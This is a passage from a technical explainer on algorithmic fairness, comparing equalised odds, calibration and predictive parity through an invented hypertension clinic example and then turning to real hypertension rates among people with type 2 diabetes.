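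Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the clinic must pick a point in the overlap of the two regions. The upper edge of the overlap follows whichever curve is lower. If the curves cross at a useful point, the clinic can use a different threshold in each group. Anywhere else on the edge, it can use a single threshold for the group with the lower curve, but it must randomise some decisions for the group with the higher curve to bring that group down to the same point. When scores are continuous, two thresholds are enough for this. The clinic flags everyone above the upper one, nobody below the lower one, and patients in between at random with a fixed probability.

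The three-score model shows what this involves. At a threshold of 0.5, group B's point lies below group A's curve, so group A can move to it. The clinic keeps flagging everyone in group A who scores 0.9, but flags only 36% of those who score 0.6, chosen at random, and 12% of those who score 0.2. (It needs two different chances because the model has only three scores.)

| | Group A, one threshold | Group A, equalised odds | Group B, both rules |
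|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 696 | 600 |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 84% | 84% |
| False positive rate | 47% | 36% | 36% |
| Wrong decisions | 180 | 220 | 260 |
| PPV | 82.5% | 84.5% | 70% |
| Hypertension among the unflagged | 20% | 37% | 20% |

No rule based on these scores can equalise error rates with fewer mistakes in total than this one. It still makes 40 more mistakes than the single threshold. In group A, the clinic misses 72 more people with hypertension and avoids 32 false alarms. Nothing changes for group B.

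Hardt and colleagues show that under equalised odds, the group for which the score works worst limits the performance of the whole rule. They regard this as an advantage, because a developer who wants better results must then find better data for that group. Smola and Smola measured how much performance is lost under equalised odds on three datasets, two about income and one about COMPAS, with ten random splits of each. Their measure of performance was sensitivity minus the false positive rate. In all 30 tests, exact equalised odds lowered performance only for the easier-to-predict group.

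If the clinic wanted only equal sensitivity, it could flag 40% of the group A patients who score 0.6 and none of those who score 0.2. Sensitivity would again be 84% in both groups, but group A would have 92 false alarms instead of 108. With finer scores, the clinic could do this without a lottery by setting group A's threshold somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9.

A hospital that has bought a closed product can also use the method without retraining the model, as long as it can record each patient's group. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is the best possible one, adjusting it afterwards gives the best possible rule with equalised odds. A later section discusses whether doctors should use different thresholds for different groups.

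### Unequal meanings and decisions by lot

Equalised odds has two drawbacks that the error rates do not show. First, a flag implies a different risk in each group, as Chouldechova's identity requires. Under the new rule, 84% of flagged patients in group A have hypertension, compared with 70% in group B. An all-clear has become much less reliable in group A, where 37% of unflagged patients have hypertension, up from 20%.

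The second drawback is that flags depend partly on chance. In group A, 24 people with a one-in-five probability of hypertension get a flag, while 128 people with a three-in-five probability do not. A doctor would struggle to explain this to one of the 128. The randomness also affects only group A, because group B has an ordinary threshold.

Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) give a similar example from American credit scores in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*. Under a rule with equalised odds, White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 had the same 50% chance of a loan, although the applicant with 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some Black applicants had a 97.2% chance, but no White applicant did.

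Small and colleagues propose letting the chance of approval rise gradually with the score. Depending on the curve, the applicant with a score of 49.5 is then 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the applicant with 25. Error rates stay almost equal and accuracy hardly changes. This seems clearly better than giving both applicants the same chance, but a patient's treatment would still depend partly on luck.

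According to *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), a reasonably accurate rule generally has to use randomness to achieve exact equality. A developer who wants everyone with the same features to get the same decision may therefore have to accept approximate equality. This is probably the better choice for a clinic, and the next section shows how much difference a small tolerance makes.

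Another proposal, from *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), is to equalise error rates by randomisation, then remove the remaining conflict with predictive parity by changing the consequences of each classification. This depends on people changing their behaviour in response. Borrowers might do so, but changing what happens after a patient is flagged does not change whether that patient already has hypertension.

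### Calibration with one kind of error equalised

A clinic that wants calibrated scores cannot have balance for both classes, but it may be able to keep balance for one. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows when this is possible. It measures errors from the scores, without a threshold. Its false positive rate is the average score of people without the condition, and its false negative rate is 1 minus the average score of people with the condition.

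For a calibrated model, the two errors rise and fall together. Perfect prediction makes both zero, and giving everyone the group's base rate as their score makes both as large as calibration allows. A clinic can start with its best calibrated scores and raise both errors to any point up to that maximum by replacing the scores of randomly chosen patients with the base rate. The scores remain calibrated because, in group B for example, 50% of the randomly chosen patients are hypertensive and all the chosen patients now score 0.5.

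To equalise one kind of error, the clinic applies this to whichever group has the smaller error. The share of patients whose scores it must replace is

$$\alpha = \frac{g_1 - g_2}{g_2^{\text{base}} - g_2}$$

where $g_1$ is the larger error, $g_2$ is the smaller one, and $g_2^{\text{base}}$ is what the smaller one would become if everyone in that group got the base rate. The method works only if $g_1$ is no larger than $g_2^{\text{base}}$. Otherwise, even replacing every score would not be enough.

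People without hypertension score 0.447 on average in group A under the three-score model, and 0.356 in group B. If everyone in group B got the base rate, the second average would rise to 0.5, so the two can be made equal. The formula gives

$$\alpha = \frac{0.447 - 0.356}{0.5 - 0.356} = 0.63$$

The clinic would have to discard the scores of 63% of group B. About 126 of the 200 people who score 0.9, nearly all of them hypertensive, would score 0.5 instead. The discrimination slope in group B would fall from 0.29 to 0.11, with no benefit to anyone in group A.

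The other half of class balance, which concerns hypertensive patients, would become worse. Their average score in group B would fall from 0.64 to 0.55, while in group A it would stay at 0.81. Pleiss and colleagues show that equalising one error while keeping calibration necessarily increases the difference in the other.

The clinic could not equalise the average scores of hypertensive patients instead. Group A's average would have to fall from 0.81 to 0.64, but replacing every score in group A with the base rate would lower it only to 0.70. The model would first have to improve in group B. In a calibrated model, the average score of people with the condition is the base rate $p$ plus $(1-p)$ times the discrimination slope, so group B's average reaches 0.70 only if its slope rises from 0.29 to at least 0.4. The clinic can equalise the average scores of people without hypertension because that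 requires a slope of at least 0.29 in group A, where the model's slope is 0.36.

A third option is to combine both errors into a single weighted error. If the clinic treats underestimating a hypertensive patient's risk as three times as bad as overestimating a healthy patient's, the average weighted error per patient is 0.54 in group A and 0.71 in group B. To equalise these, the clinic would have to replace 58% of the scores in group A. The choice of which error to equalise therefore determines which group loses information. Pleiss and colleagues prove that a calibrated model can equalise two different weighted errors only if it predicts perfectly.

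The method had mixed results on real data. One dataset had 906 adults, some with heart conditions, divided into middle-aged people and seniors. With the same three-to-one weighting as in the clinic example, the original models already had nearly equal weighted error for the two groups, so the method changed little, but the groups still experienced different kinds of error. On income data, equalising one error between men and women made the other more unequal. On COMPAS data, the method was infeasible, because matching the average score of Black defendants who did not reoffend would have required scores for White defendants that were worse than giving everyone the base rate.

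Pleiss and colleagues criticise their own solution because it makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and because it decides at random who bears the loss. They think most practitioners would object, especially in health care and criminal justice. A different algorithm could spread the loss more evenly but could not reduce it, because theirs already reaches the lowest error compatible with both requirements.

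The objection seems particularly strong in medicine. A clinic that replaced a score of 0.9 with 0.5 would be withholding a result it already had, and the patient might go untreated. Still, the method is easy to apply by accident or without much thought, because AIF360, a free software toolkit, includes it ready-made. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on such methods, notes that it worsens performance for one group and that experiments show no guarantee of how well it works.

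### A calibrated score with equal error rates at one threshold

Lazar and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Resolution in Algorithmic Fairness*, found a less damaging compromise, which is to require calibration of the score and equalised odds of the flags. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies when both criteria are required of the score, and Chouldechova's applies when both are required of the flags. Neither proof applies when one criterion is required of the score and the other of the flags.

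The calibrated scores made from the clinic's original flags were an example, at a threshold of 0.5. Lazar and Vijaykumar work out when such a score exists. Let $t$ be the threshold. Flags can come from a calibrated score with that threshold if and only if, in every group,

$$PPV \ge t \qquad \text{and} \qquad NPV > 1 - t$$

where $NPV$ is the negative predictive value.

If the scores are calibrated, PPV is the average score of the flagged patients, which is at least $t$ because each of them scores at least $t$. Likewise, the share of unflagged patients with the condition is below $t$. Conversely, if a set of flags meets the two conditions, each patient can be given a score equal to the frequency of the condition among people with the same flag and group. These scores are calibrated, and the threshold $t$ separates the flagged patients from the unflagged ones.

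The original flags can therefore be used with any common threshold above 0.40 (the share of cases among unflagged patients in group A) and up to and including 0.73 (the PPV in group B). The groups' predictive values can still differ, because the conditions require only that each value be high enough to justify acting on the flags.

To find out whether a clinic can meet the conditions with equal error rates, Lazar and Vijaykumar rewrite them in terms of the ROC curve. With equal error rates, PPV is lower in the group with the lower base rate, so the first condition is harder to meet there. The second is harder to meet in the group with the higher base rate. For the clinic this gives

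$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{FPR} \ge \frac{t}{1-t} \times \frac{1-p_B}{p_B}, \qquad \frac{1-FPR}{1-\text{sensitivity}} > \frac{1-t}{t} \times \frac{p_A}{1-p_A}$$

They prove (Theorem 4 in the published version) that the two fairness demands are compatible exactly when the groups' ROC regions share a point that satisfies both inequalities.

At a threshold of 0.6, the right-hand sides are 1.5 and 1.56. On the graph, the points that satisfy each inequality lie above a straight line, and the two lines meet at a false positive rate of 0.42 and a sensitivity of 0.625. Corollary 5 gives a quick test. If the lines meet at a false positive rate between 0 and 1, both groups' ROC curves must pass above that point.

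This requirement is fairly easy to meet. If the underlying scores of people with and without hypertension follow normal distributions with the same spread, the curve passes exactly through the meeting point when the two averages are 0.53 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.646. So an AUC of about 0.65 or more in each group is enough. The three-score model's AUCs, 0.82 and 0.79, are well above that. The equalised rule in the table above, with a sensitivity of 84% and a false positive rate of 36%, satisfies both inequalities.

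The test is only needed for thresholds between the two base rates. If the clinic gives everyone the base rate of their group, a threshold of 0.6 flags all of group A and nobody in group B. Error rates are then as unequal as they can be, and only a model with some ability to discriminate can correct this. A threshold above 0.7 flags nobody, and one of 0.5 or below flags everybody. Both make error rates equal, so a solution always exists at these thresholds, but it may be worthless.

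At a threshold of 0.8, for example, a flag in group B is justified only if sensitivity is at least four times the false positive rate. A model with an AUC of 0.65 and normally distributed scores can achieve this only by flagging the very highest scores, which identifies about 3% of people with hypertension. At a threshold of 0.2, the same model would have to flag practically everyone. Better models are less restricted, though sometimes only slightly. The three-score model narrowly fails at 0.8 because its sensitivity in group A is never more than 3.9 times its false positive rate, so its only solution is to flag nobody.

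Under the equalised rule, group B can keep its three scores, but group A cannot. Some group A patients who scored 0.6 are no longer flagged, so their scores must move below the threshold, while some who scored 0.2 must move above it. The simplest calibrated version gives everyone in group A a score of either 0.84 or 0.37. Lazar and Vijaykumar use a second algorithm to find the scores closest to the originals, which generally requires moving some patients at random. The agreement between groups also holds only at the chosen threshold. Giving nobody a score within a range of thresholds extends the agreement to that range, but makes the conditions harder to meet.

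Lazar and Vijaykumar tested a method of adjusting risk scores, using ProPublica's COMPAS data on 6,150 Black and White defendants. They treated not reoffending as the positive outcome and set the threshold at a probability of 0.54. The adjusted scores eliminated the differences in error rates between the groups and remained calibrated for both.

The ROC condition makes this result unsurprising. With the base rates in ProPublica's data, the lines meet roughly where a rule clears half of those who reoffend and a little over 60% of those who do not. ProPublica's cut-off already cleared 48% and 77% of these groups among White defendants. It cleared 28% and 55% among Black defendants, and clearing some of the remaining Black defendants at random would raise those figures to 50% and 69%. Both racial groups can therefore get above the meeting point. Pleiss and colleagues found calibration incompatible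 with equalising even one type of error on COMPAS data, but they compared average scores, which depend on the whole range of scores. Equal error rates at one threshold are much easier to achieve.

The loss of accuracy can be small. In another test, Lazar and Vijaykumar used American survey data to predict whether people would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility payments. They required only that sensitivity be equal for people with more and less education.

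| | Sensitivity, more / less educated | False positive rate, more / less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 79.5% / 66.1% | 34.1% / 25.5% | 0.517 |
| Equal sensitivity, calibrated | 72.7% / 72.7% | 29.9% / 33.9% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive features left out | 60.3% / 51.8% | 20.2% / 23.0% | 0.591 |

Hardt and colleagues' method gave the same error rates and the same loss as the second row, so adding calibration did not increase the lender's loss. Leaving out sensitive features such as demographic information did more harm than the correction, lowering sensitivity in both groups and still leaving a gap of more than eight percentage points.

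### Equal predictive values

Some clinics may care more about how reliable a flag is than about error rates. They would want equal PPV and an equally reliable all-clear in each group. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee both. The three-score model fails to provide them at a threshold of 0.5 but does so at 0.9, where 90% of flagged patients and 40% of unflagged patients in each group have hypertension.

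It succeeds because the unflagged patients in each group happen to be split equally between scores of 0.6 and 0.2. But the clinic then misses 320 of the 500 hypertensive people in group B, compared with 160 of the 700 in group A.

Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, give a method for finding such rules. They plot the pairs of predictive values that each group's scores allow and look for a pair that both groups share. The shared PPV must be above the higher base rate (70% in the clinic), and the proportion of cases among unflagged people must be below the lower one (50%). The scores set further limits, because a group's PPV cannot exceed its highest score. A shared pair is harder to find with more than two groups.

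When the groups can share a pair of error rates, reaching it usually requires a different decision rule for each group, with at least one rule partly random. In the COMPAS data, the most accurate solution flags all Black defendants who score 5 or more, but flags White defendants partly at random. The nearest fixed threshold for White defendants would be 6.

Benger and Ligett also tried the method on FICO credit scores, where a positive prediction means that someone will repay. The most accurate rule was right 88.2% of the time. Among the people it predicted would repay, 91% of White and 79% of Black borrowers did. Among those it predicted would default, 20% of White and 13% of Black borrowers repaid. Under the corrected rule, 91% of those predicted to repay did so in both groups, but overall accuracy fell to 86.8%. The share of predicted defaulters who repaid also rose to 23% in both groups,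 so predictions of default became less reliable for everyone. On Californian income data, accuracy fell less, from 81.9% to 81.7%.

If the model is imperfect, all these rules still violate equalised odds. Benger and Ligett can choose the rule that violates it least, and they report that this rule's accuracy is often close to the best available.

### The combinations compared

The table assumes unequal base rates and an imperfect but useful model.

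| Combination | Possible? | Condition | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds alone | Yes | The clinic may use group membership and chance | Lower accuracy in the easier-to-predict group; flags mean different things |
| Equal sensitivity alone | Yes | Separate thresholds, with finely graded scores | Unequal false positive rates |
| Calibration and both halves of class balance | No | – | – |
| Calibration and one half of class balance, or one weighted cost | Sometimes | The larger error is no greater than the other group's error would be if everyone in it got the base rate | Random patients lose their individual scores; other errors can become more unequal |
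| Calibrated score and equalised odds at one threshold | Often | In each group, PPV is at least $t$ and NPV is above $1-t$; between the base rates, both ROC curves pass above the meeting point | Coarser scores, some randomness, unequal PPV, and unequal error rates at other thresholds |
| Equal PPV and equal NPV | Sometimes | Both groups' scores allow the same pair of values | Unequal error rates, usually some randomness |
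| Equalised odds and equal PPV | Almost never | No false positives, or no true positives | Many missed cases, or useless flags |

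## How large is the conflict when small differences are allowed?

A clinic would hardly mind if its model found 80% of hypertension cases in one group and 79% in the other, so it needs to know the minimum difference between groups that the theorems imply. For calibrated scores, a short formula gives this minimum. For flags, it also depends on how common the condition is and how many patients the clinic selects.

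### The approximate theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a version of their theorem with a relative tolerance, $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the number of people with the condition at each score must be within 5% of the number that the score implies, and each half of class balance must hold to within 5%. Scores that pass must fall into one of two cases. Either the base rates differ by no more than $f(\varepsilon)$, or people with the condition score at least $1-f(\varepsilon)$ on average in both groups, where

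$$f(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\times \max\left(1,\; 3\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \tfrac{3}{4}\right)$$

| Relative tolerance | Base-rate gap above which the theorem excludes anything | Average score it then requires among people with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.5 points | 0.90 |
| 5% | 32 points | 0.68 |
| 10% | 54 points | 0.46 |

At the clinic, where the gap is 20 points, the theorem excludes nothing at a tolerance of 5% and starts to matter only below about 2.6%. Even with a gap of 40 points, a 5% tolerance would require an average score of only 0.68 among hypertensive patients, and the three-score model already gives them 0.81 in group A. The proof gives a slightly stronger result than the theorem states, because the requirement on scores applies once the gap exceeds $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. At a 5% tolerance that is 22 points, which is still more than the clinic's gap.

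The theorem was meant to show, and does show, that relaxing the criteria slightly does not remove the conflict. But $f$ shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the tolerance, so it is a poor guide to the differences a clinic might accept.

### An exact formula for calibrated scores

In the three-score model, group B's hypertensive patients score 0.644 on average and its other patients score 0.356. Suppose group A's patients had the same two averages. Since 70% of group A is hypertensive, the group's overall average would be 0.7 × 0.644 + 0.3 × 0.356 = 0.558. Calibration requires that average to equal the share of the group with hypertension, 0.70, which is 0.142 higher. Group A's average score must therefore be higher than group B's among people with hypertension, people without it, or both.

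The equation from the exact proof, with $y$ for the average score of people with the condition and $x$ for that of people without it, holds in each group:

$$p_A\,y_A + (1-p_A)\,x_A = p_A, \qquad p_B\,y_B + (1-p_B)\,x_B = p_B$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

$$p_A\,(y_A-y_B) + (1-p_A)\,(x_A-x_B) = (p_A-p_B)\,(1-\text{slope}_B)$$

where $\text{slope}_B = y_B - x_B$ is group B's discrimination slope. For the three-score model, the left side is 0.7 × 0.165 + 0.3 × 0.091 = 0.142, and the right side is 0.20 × (1 − 0.288) = 0.142.

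The left side is a weighted average of the two differences that class balance requires to be zero, so they cannot both be below 0.142. Swapping the groups gives the same formula with group A's slope. A calibrated model therefore cannot meet a tolerance below the base-rate gap multiplied by one minus the lower of the two slopes. If the slopes are equal, both differences equal this bound.

One can also turn this around and ask how good the model must be. To stay within a tolerance $t$, its slope in each group must be at least $1 - t/(p_A-p_B)$:

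| Base-rate gap | Tolerance 1 point | Tolerance 5 points | Tolerance 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 points | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20 points | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 40 points | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

A zero means no conflict is left, since the clinic could give everyone the base rate of their group and stay within the tolerance. With its own gap of 20 points and a tolerance of 5, the clinic needs a slope of 0.75, but the three-score model has a slope of only 0.36 in group A and 0.29 in group B. A slope of 0.75 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97 if half of a group has the condition and the underlying scores follow normal distributions with the same spread.

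The slope has another meaning that explains why weak models suffer most. In a calibrated model, people with the condition score $E[S^2]/p$ on average, because a share $s$ of the patients at each score $s$ has the condition. People without it score $(p-E[S^2])/(1-p)$. The difference simplifies to

$$\text{slope} = \frac{E[S^2]-p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{\text{Var}(S)}{p(1-p)}$$

The denominator is the variance of a perfect model's scores, which are all 0 or 1. The slope is therefore the variance of a model's scores as a share of the maximum possible. A weak model gives all patients scores close to their group's base rate, so its slope is near zero, and the average scores of equally ill patients in different groups differ by almost the whole base-rate gap.

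Smola and Smola give a more general identity that also covers miscalibrated scores, and they use it to derive a bound in which the permitted error is proportional to the tolerance, not to its square root. For calibrated scores, the bound is still at least twice as loose as the identity. With a 5-point tolerance at the clinic, the bound requires a slope of 0.5 in group B, while the identity requires 0.75.

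Their identity also shows how much a clinic gains by relaxing calibration. Suppose the model underestimates group A's average risk by 3.5 percentage points and overestimates group B's by 2.5, an error of 5% of the base rate in each group. The slope required in group B then falls from 0.75 to 0.45, but the clinic would close the gap by understating risk in the group with more disease.

A similar trade applies to flags if the clinic wants equal flagging rates as well as equal error rates. Smola and Smola prove that sensitivity minus the false positive rate can be no larger than

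$$\frac{\text{difference in flagging rates} + \text{larger difference in error rates}}{\text{base-rate gap}}$$

For the clinic's original flags, sensitivity minus the false positive rate is 0.5, so the difference in error rates and the difference in flagging rates must add up to at least 10 points. At present the error rates are equal and the flagging rates differ by 10 points. If the clinic moved group A to a sensitivity of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%, it would flag 60% of group A and 55% of group B. The groups would then differ by 5 points in sensitivity, false positive rate and flagging rate, and the difference in PPV would be slightly larger than before.

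### How many combinations of error rates are acceptable?

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) make the most optimistic case for tolerances in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They argue that practitioners seldom need exact equality and that differences of 2, 5 or 10 percentage points may be satisfactory, depending on the use. Developers know the base rates before they build a model, so they can check whether the criteria are compatible once the people concerned have agreed on a tolerance.

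They start with the false positive rate, the false negative rate (one minus sensitivity) and accuracy, which is the share of all decisions that are correct. Every possible pair of false positive and false negative rates is a point in a square. If all three measures may differ between groups by up to $t$, and the base-rate gap is $g$, the acceptable pairs are those in which the two error rates are within $2t/g$ of each other. They fill a band along the diagonal with area

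$$\frac{4t}{g} - \frac{4t^2}{g^2}$$

With a 5-point tolerance and a 20-point gap, the band covers 75% of the square. It covers the whole square when the tolerance reaches half the gap, and the formula does not apply to larger tolerances.

This result is less striking than it looks, because accuracy is an easy criterion to add. A model that is wrong about 25% of the people with a condition and 25% of those without it is 75% accurate in every group, whatever the base rates. Equal accuracy was therefore already possible without allowing small differences. The clinic's original flags, for example, are 77% accurate in group A and 75% in group B.

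The real conflict involves PPV. Bell and colleagues found no simple area formula for it, so they used a computer to count the solutions, meaning the acceptable combinations of whole-number percentages. When they required exact equality, they found solutions only for equal base rates. Over all pairs of base rates, the number of solutions rose from 3,640 with exact equality to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they still found many solutions when base rates differed by less than 20 points. They call this good news because gaps of 10 to 15 points are common. Solutions were most common when both base rates were near 50%, and somewhat more common at higher PPVs.

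The table below shows what such a solution would involve for the clinic. In the middle column, both groups have a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 30%. In the last column, both rates differ between the groups by the full 5 points allowed, to bring the PPVs together. The first group has a sensitivity of 77% and a false positive rate of 32%, and the second has 82% and 27%.

| Base rates | PPV with equal error rates | PPV with error rates 5 points apart |
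|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 86% and 73% | 85% and 75% |
| 60% and 50% | 80% and 73% | 78% and 75% |
| 10% and 5% | 23% and 12% | 21% and 14% |

With a 10-point gap, an ordinary model can meet all three criteria to within 5 points, so Bell and colleagues' optimism is justified in that case. With the clinic's gap, the model would have to be much better to do so. False positive rates of 18% in group A and 13% in group B, with PPVs of 91% and 86%, would be low enough, but reaching them would require roughly halving the number of false alarms while still finding as many cases.

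The last row fails although its base rates are only 5 percentage points apart. PPV depends on the odds of having the condition, and the odds at 10% are 2.1 times the odds at 5%, close to the clinic's ratio of 2.3. For a rare disease, a small gap in percentage points can therefore produce a large conflict over PPV.

Using the tolerance also disadvantages the group with more disease. To bring the PPVs together, the clinic has to give that group a lower sensitivity and a higher false positive rate than the other group.

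A count of solutions also includes some that meet the tolerance but would be unacceptable in practice. Suppose the clinic flags 50 people in group A by lottery, of whom 35 on average have hypertension, and in group B flags 25 people with hypertension and 11 without. Sensitivity is 5% in both groups, the false positive rates are 5% and 2%, and the PPVs are 70% and 69%. The groups are within 5 percentage points of each other on all three measures, but the clinic has missed 95% of its cases and used no information about the patients in group A.

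### The experiment on real data

Bell and colleagues then looked for solutions in five datasets, covering Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi diabetes patients and the American Community Survey. These gave 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of dividing people into groups. For each combination, they used an optimisation program to try to select a fixed share of the people with as high a PPV as possible, up to 70%, while keeping the groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs similar. Rates counted as similar if each group's rate, divided by a reference group's, was between 0.8 and 1.2, whereas the theoretical part used a 5-point tolerance.

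In 29 of the 32 combinations, the program succeeded for at least some selection sizes. The three failures had base-rate gaps of 6, 15 and 18 percentage points, but the program succeeded with several gaps of around 20 points. The odds ratio between the groups with the highest and lowest base rates explains the failures better than the gap does. It was 2.7 to 3.9 in the three failures and 2.4 or less in all but one of the successes.

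The exception is the diabetes data, which come from a symptom questionnaire given to 520 patients at a hospital in Sylhet. Diabetes affected 90% of the women and 45% of the men, so the odds of having it were about 11 times as high for women. The program still found solutions when it selected between 5% and 10% of the patients.

The base rates imply that there were 192 women and 328 men. The following selection of 40 people is an illustration, not one that Bell and colleagues report, but it passes their test:

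| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| With diabetes | 173 | 147 |
| Without diabetes | 19 | 181 |
| Selected | 4 | 36 |
| Selected and diabetic | 3 | 25 |
| PPV | 75% | 69% |
| False positive rate | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| False negative rate | 98.3% | 83.0% |
| Sensitivity | 1.7% | 17.0% |

All three ratios are between 0.8 and 1.2, yet the selection finds diabetic men ten times as often as diabetic women. No other choice of 40 people could remove this imbalance and still pass, because with such unequal odds of diabetes, similar false positive rates and similar PPVs require sensitivity to be at least four times as high in men. The selection passes because it misses almost everybody with diabetes. Its false negative rates are 98% in women and 83% in men, a ratio of only 1.18.

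### Selecting only a few patients

Bell and colleagues conclude that limited resources can make fairness easier to achieve. A hospital with few places on a programme will take the patients with the highest scores. If the scores are calibrated, this raises PPV, and Bell and colleagues found more solutions at high PPVs.

That argument is sound but incomplete. The diabetes example shows a less welcome reason why false negative rates can be similar across groups. When a programme selects very few of the people who need it, its false negative rate is close to 100% in every group, so the rates must be similar. The three failures fit this explanation. Their outcomes affected between 7% and 22% of people, so even a selection of 5% could include a sizeable share of the cases, and the false negative rates could differ more between groups.

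How much this matters depends on the model's purpose. A hospital with only 40 places cannot avoid missing most patients, and may reasonably care most about who gets the places. The invented clinic, with 1,200 people with hypertension, would gain little from a model that is fair only when it flags 100 patients.

The choice between differences and ratios matters here too. Bell and colleagues used ratios because false positive rates of 0.2% and 4% differ by less than 5 points, although one is 20 times the other. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) raises the same objection to differences, but adds that ratios exaggerate trivial gaps when both rates are tiny. It proposes a ratio with a floor, below which differences in risk stop counting. In the diabetes data, false negative rates of 1.7% and 17% would fail any sensible test based on ratios. A clinic could avoid the problem by comparing sensitivities,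 which contain the same information.

### From acceptable rates to a working model

A more basic limitation is that the program had access to people's outcomes when it selected them. Bell and colleagues reason that if a suitable set of people exists, a function that picks them out exists too, since it could list them. But a doctor knows only a patient's features, and two patients with identical features may have different outcomes. The experiment can therefore show that a target is impossible to reach on a dataset, but not that any model reaches it. Bell and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they leave open how to find such a model.

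In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) make this criticism and offer a way round it. They start from an existing model and consider only the error rates that its ROC curves allow in each group, as Hardt and colleagues did. Equal PPV is awkward because PPV is a ratio, so they fix a central value, such as 80%, and require every group's PPV to be within half the tolerance of it. Each limit then becomes a straight line on the ROC graph, and a standard optimisation method finds the most accurate rule within these limits. They repeat this for different central values.

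On COMPAS and American income data, their rules approximately satisfied equal flagging rates, equalised odds and predictive parity all at once. The rules changed few of the original model's decisions and lost little accuracy. This is better evidence for relaxing the criteria than the optimisation experiment, because the rules came from real scores. However, the base rates in the COMPAS data differ by only 12 or 13 points and are not far from 50%, and in theory solutions are easiest to find under these conditions.

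Later papers have mostly accepted Bell and colleagues' conclusion. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) says the impossibility theorems often overstate the trade-offs developers face in practice. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites the finding that allowing small violations can make it possible to meet several criteria together, and that better models have more room to do so. The discrimination-slope formula is consistent with both points, but also shows how much better a calibrated model would have to be for small violations to be enough.

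A clinic must also measure these differences in a limited number of patients. The diabetes data include only 19 women without diabetes, so one extra false positive raises their false positive rate by more than 5 points. The invented clinic has 300 people without hypertension in group A and 500 in group B. If its true false positive rate were 30% in both groups, the measured rates would still differ by more than 5 points about one time in seven.

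*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) separates two purposes of an audit, certifying a violation and screening for problems. Certification needs a test that rarely flags a model whose true difference is anywhere within the tolerance. Screening needs a test that is more sensitive to differences just beyond it, at a greater risk of false alarms. A hospital monitoring its own model would probably want the screening test, while a regulator deciding on a penalty would want the certification test.

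## Does the conflict bind when predicting hypertension in type 2 diabetes?

The invented clinic had a base-rate gap of 20 percentage points. The conflict's effect on a real clinic depends on how much hypertension rates differ between its patient groups, how well its model separates people with and without hypertension, and what its doctors do when the model flags a patient. Neither of the two published models below has results for separate patient groups, so part of the answer has to be calculated.

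### How common is hypertension in people with diabetes?

The base rate of hypertension among American adults with diabetes depends on the definition. CDC's *National Diabetes Statistics Report* puts it at 80.6% if hypertension means a reading of at least 130/80 mm Hg or taking medication for high blood pressure, and at 70.8% with a cut-off of 140/90. In *Hypertension Subtypes and Diabetes*, Jones, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the lower cut-off to national survey data from 1999 to 2020 and found hypertension in 77.8% of adults with diabetes and 43.2% of those without. These figures include type 1 diabetes. For type 2 alone, survey results reported by HealthDay, a medical news service, imply about 78%, since 8.7% of adults had both conditions and 2.4% had only type 2 diabetes.

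The best figures by ethnicity come from British general practice. In *Ethnic differences in the severity and clinical management of type 2 diabetes*, Mathur, Palla and colleagues (2020) studied 179,886 adults diagnosed with type 2 diabetes between 2004 and 2016. When their diabetes was diagnosed, 50.6% of White patients already had a recorded diagnosis of hypertension, compared with 46.7% of Black patients and 33.3% of South Asian patients. The gap of 17.3 percentage points between White and South Asian patients is close to the gap in the invented clinic.

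Age explains some of this, since the White patients averaged 63 years old and the South Asian patients 53. But age probably doesn't explain all of it, because South Asian patients still had lower blood pressure after Mathur and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and deprivation.

The gaps also depend on what counts as hypertension. More patients had a prescription for blood pressure drugs than had a recorded diagnosis: 61.4% of White patients, 48.9% of Black patients and 40.1% of South Asian patients. If everyone with a prescription counted as hypertensive, the gap between White and Black patients would grow from 3.9 points to 12.5. That is probably too many, because doctors also prescribe these drugs for heart disease, which was much more common in the White patients. Still, a developer who chose prescriptions as the label would face a much larger conflict than one who chose diagnoses. (A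 later section covers hypertension that nobody has diagnosed.)

The evidence on age and sex is weaker. *Prevalence and Associated Factors of Hypertension Among Diabetic Individuals* reports on 295 people with diabetes in the Sylhet region of Bangladesh. Hypertension affected 52.1% of those aged 30 to 40, 63.8% of those aged 41 to 55 and 69.4% of those over 55. It affected 61.6% of men and 58.3% of women, but the sample included only 24 women. Neither difference was statistically significant. The increase with age is still plausible, since hypertension becomes much more common with age in the general population. The direction of the sex difference may vary from place to place. In an older American study of public clinics, *Cardiovascular comorbidities among public health clinic patients with diabetes*, men were less likely than women to have hypertension.

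That study also followed patients over time, which matters for models that predict new cases. At the start, 51.8% had hypertension, and by the end 77.3% had received a diagnosis. New diagnoses were more frequent in older patients, and more frequent in African-American patients than in any other ethnic group.

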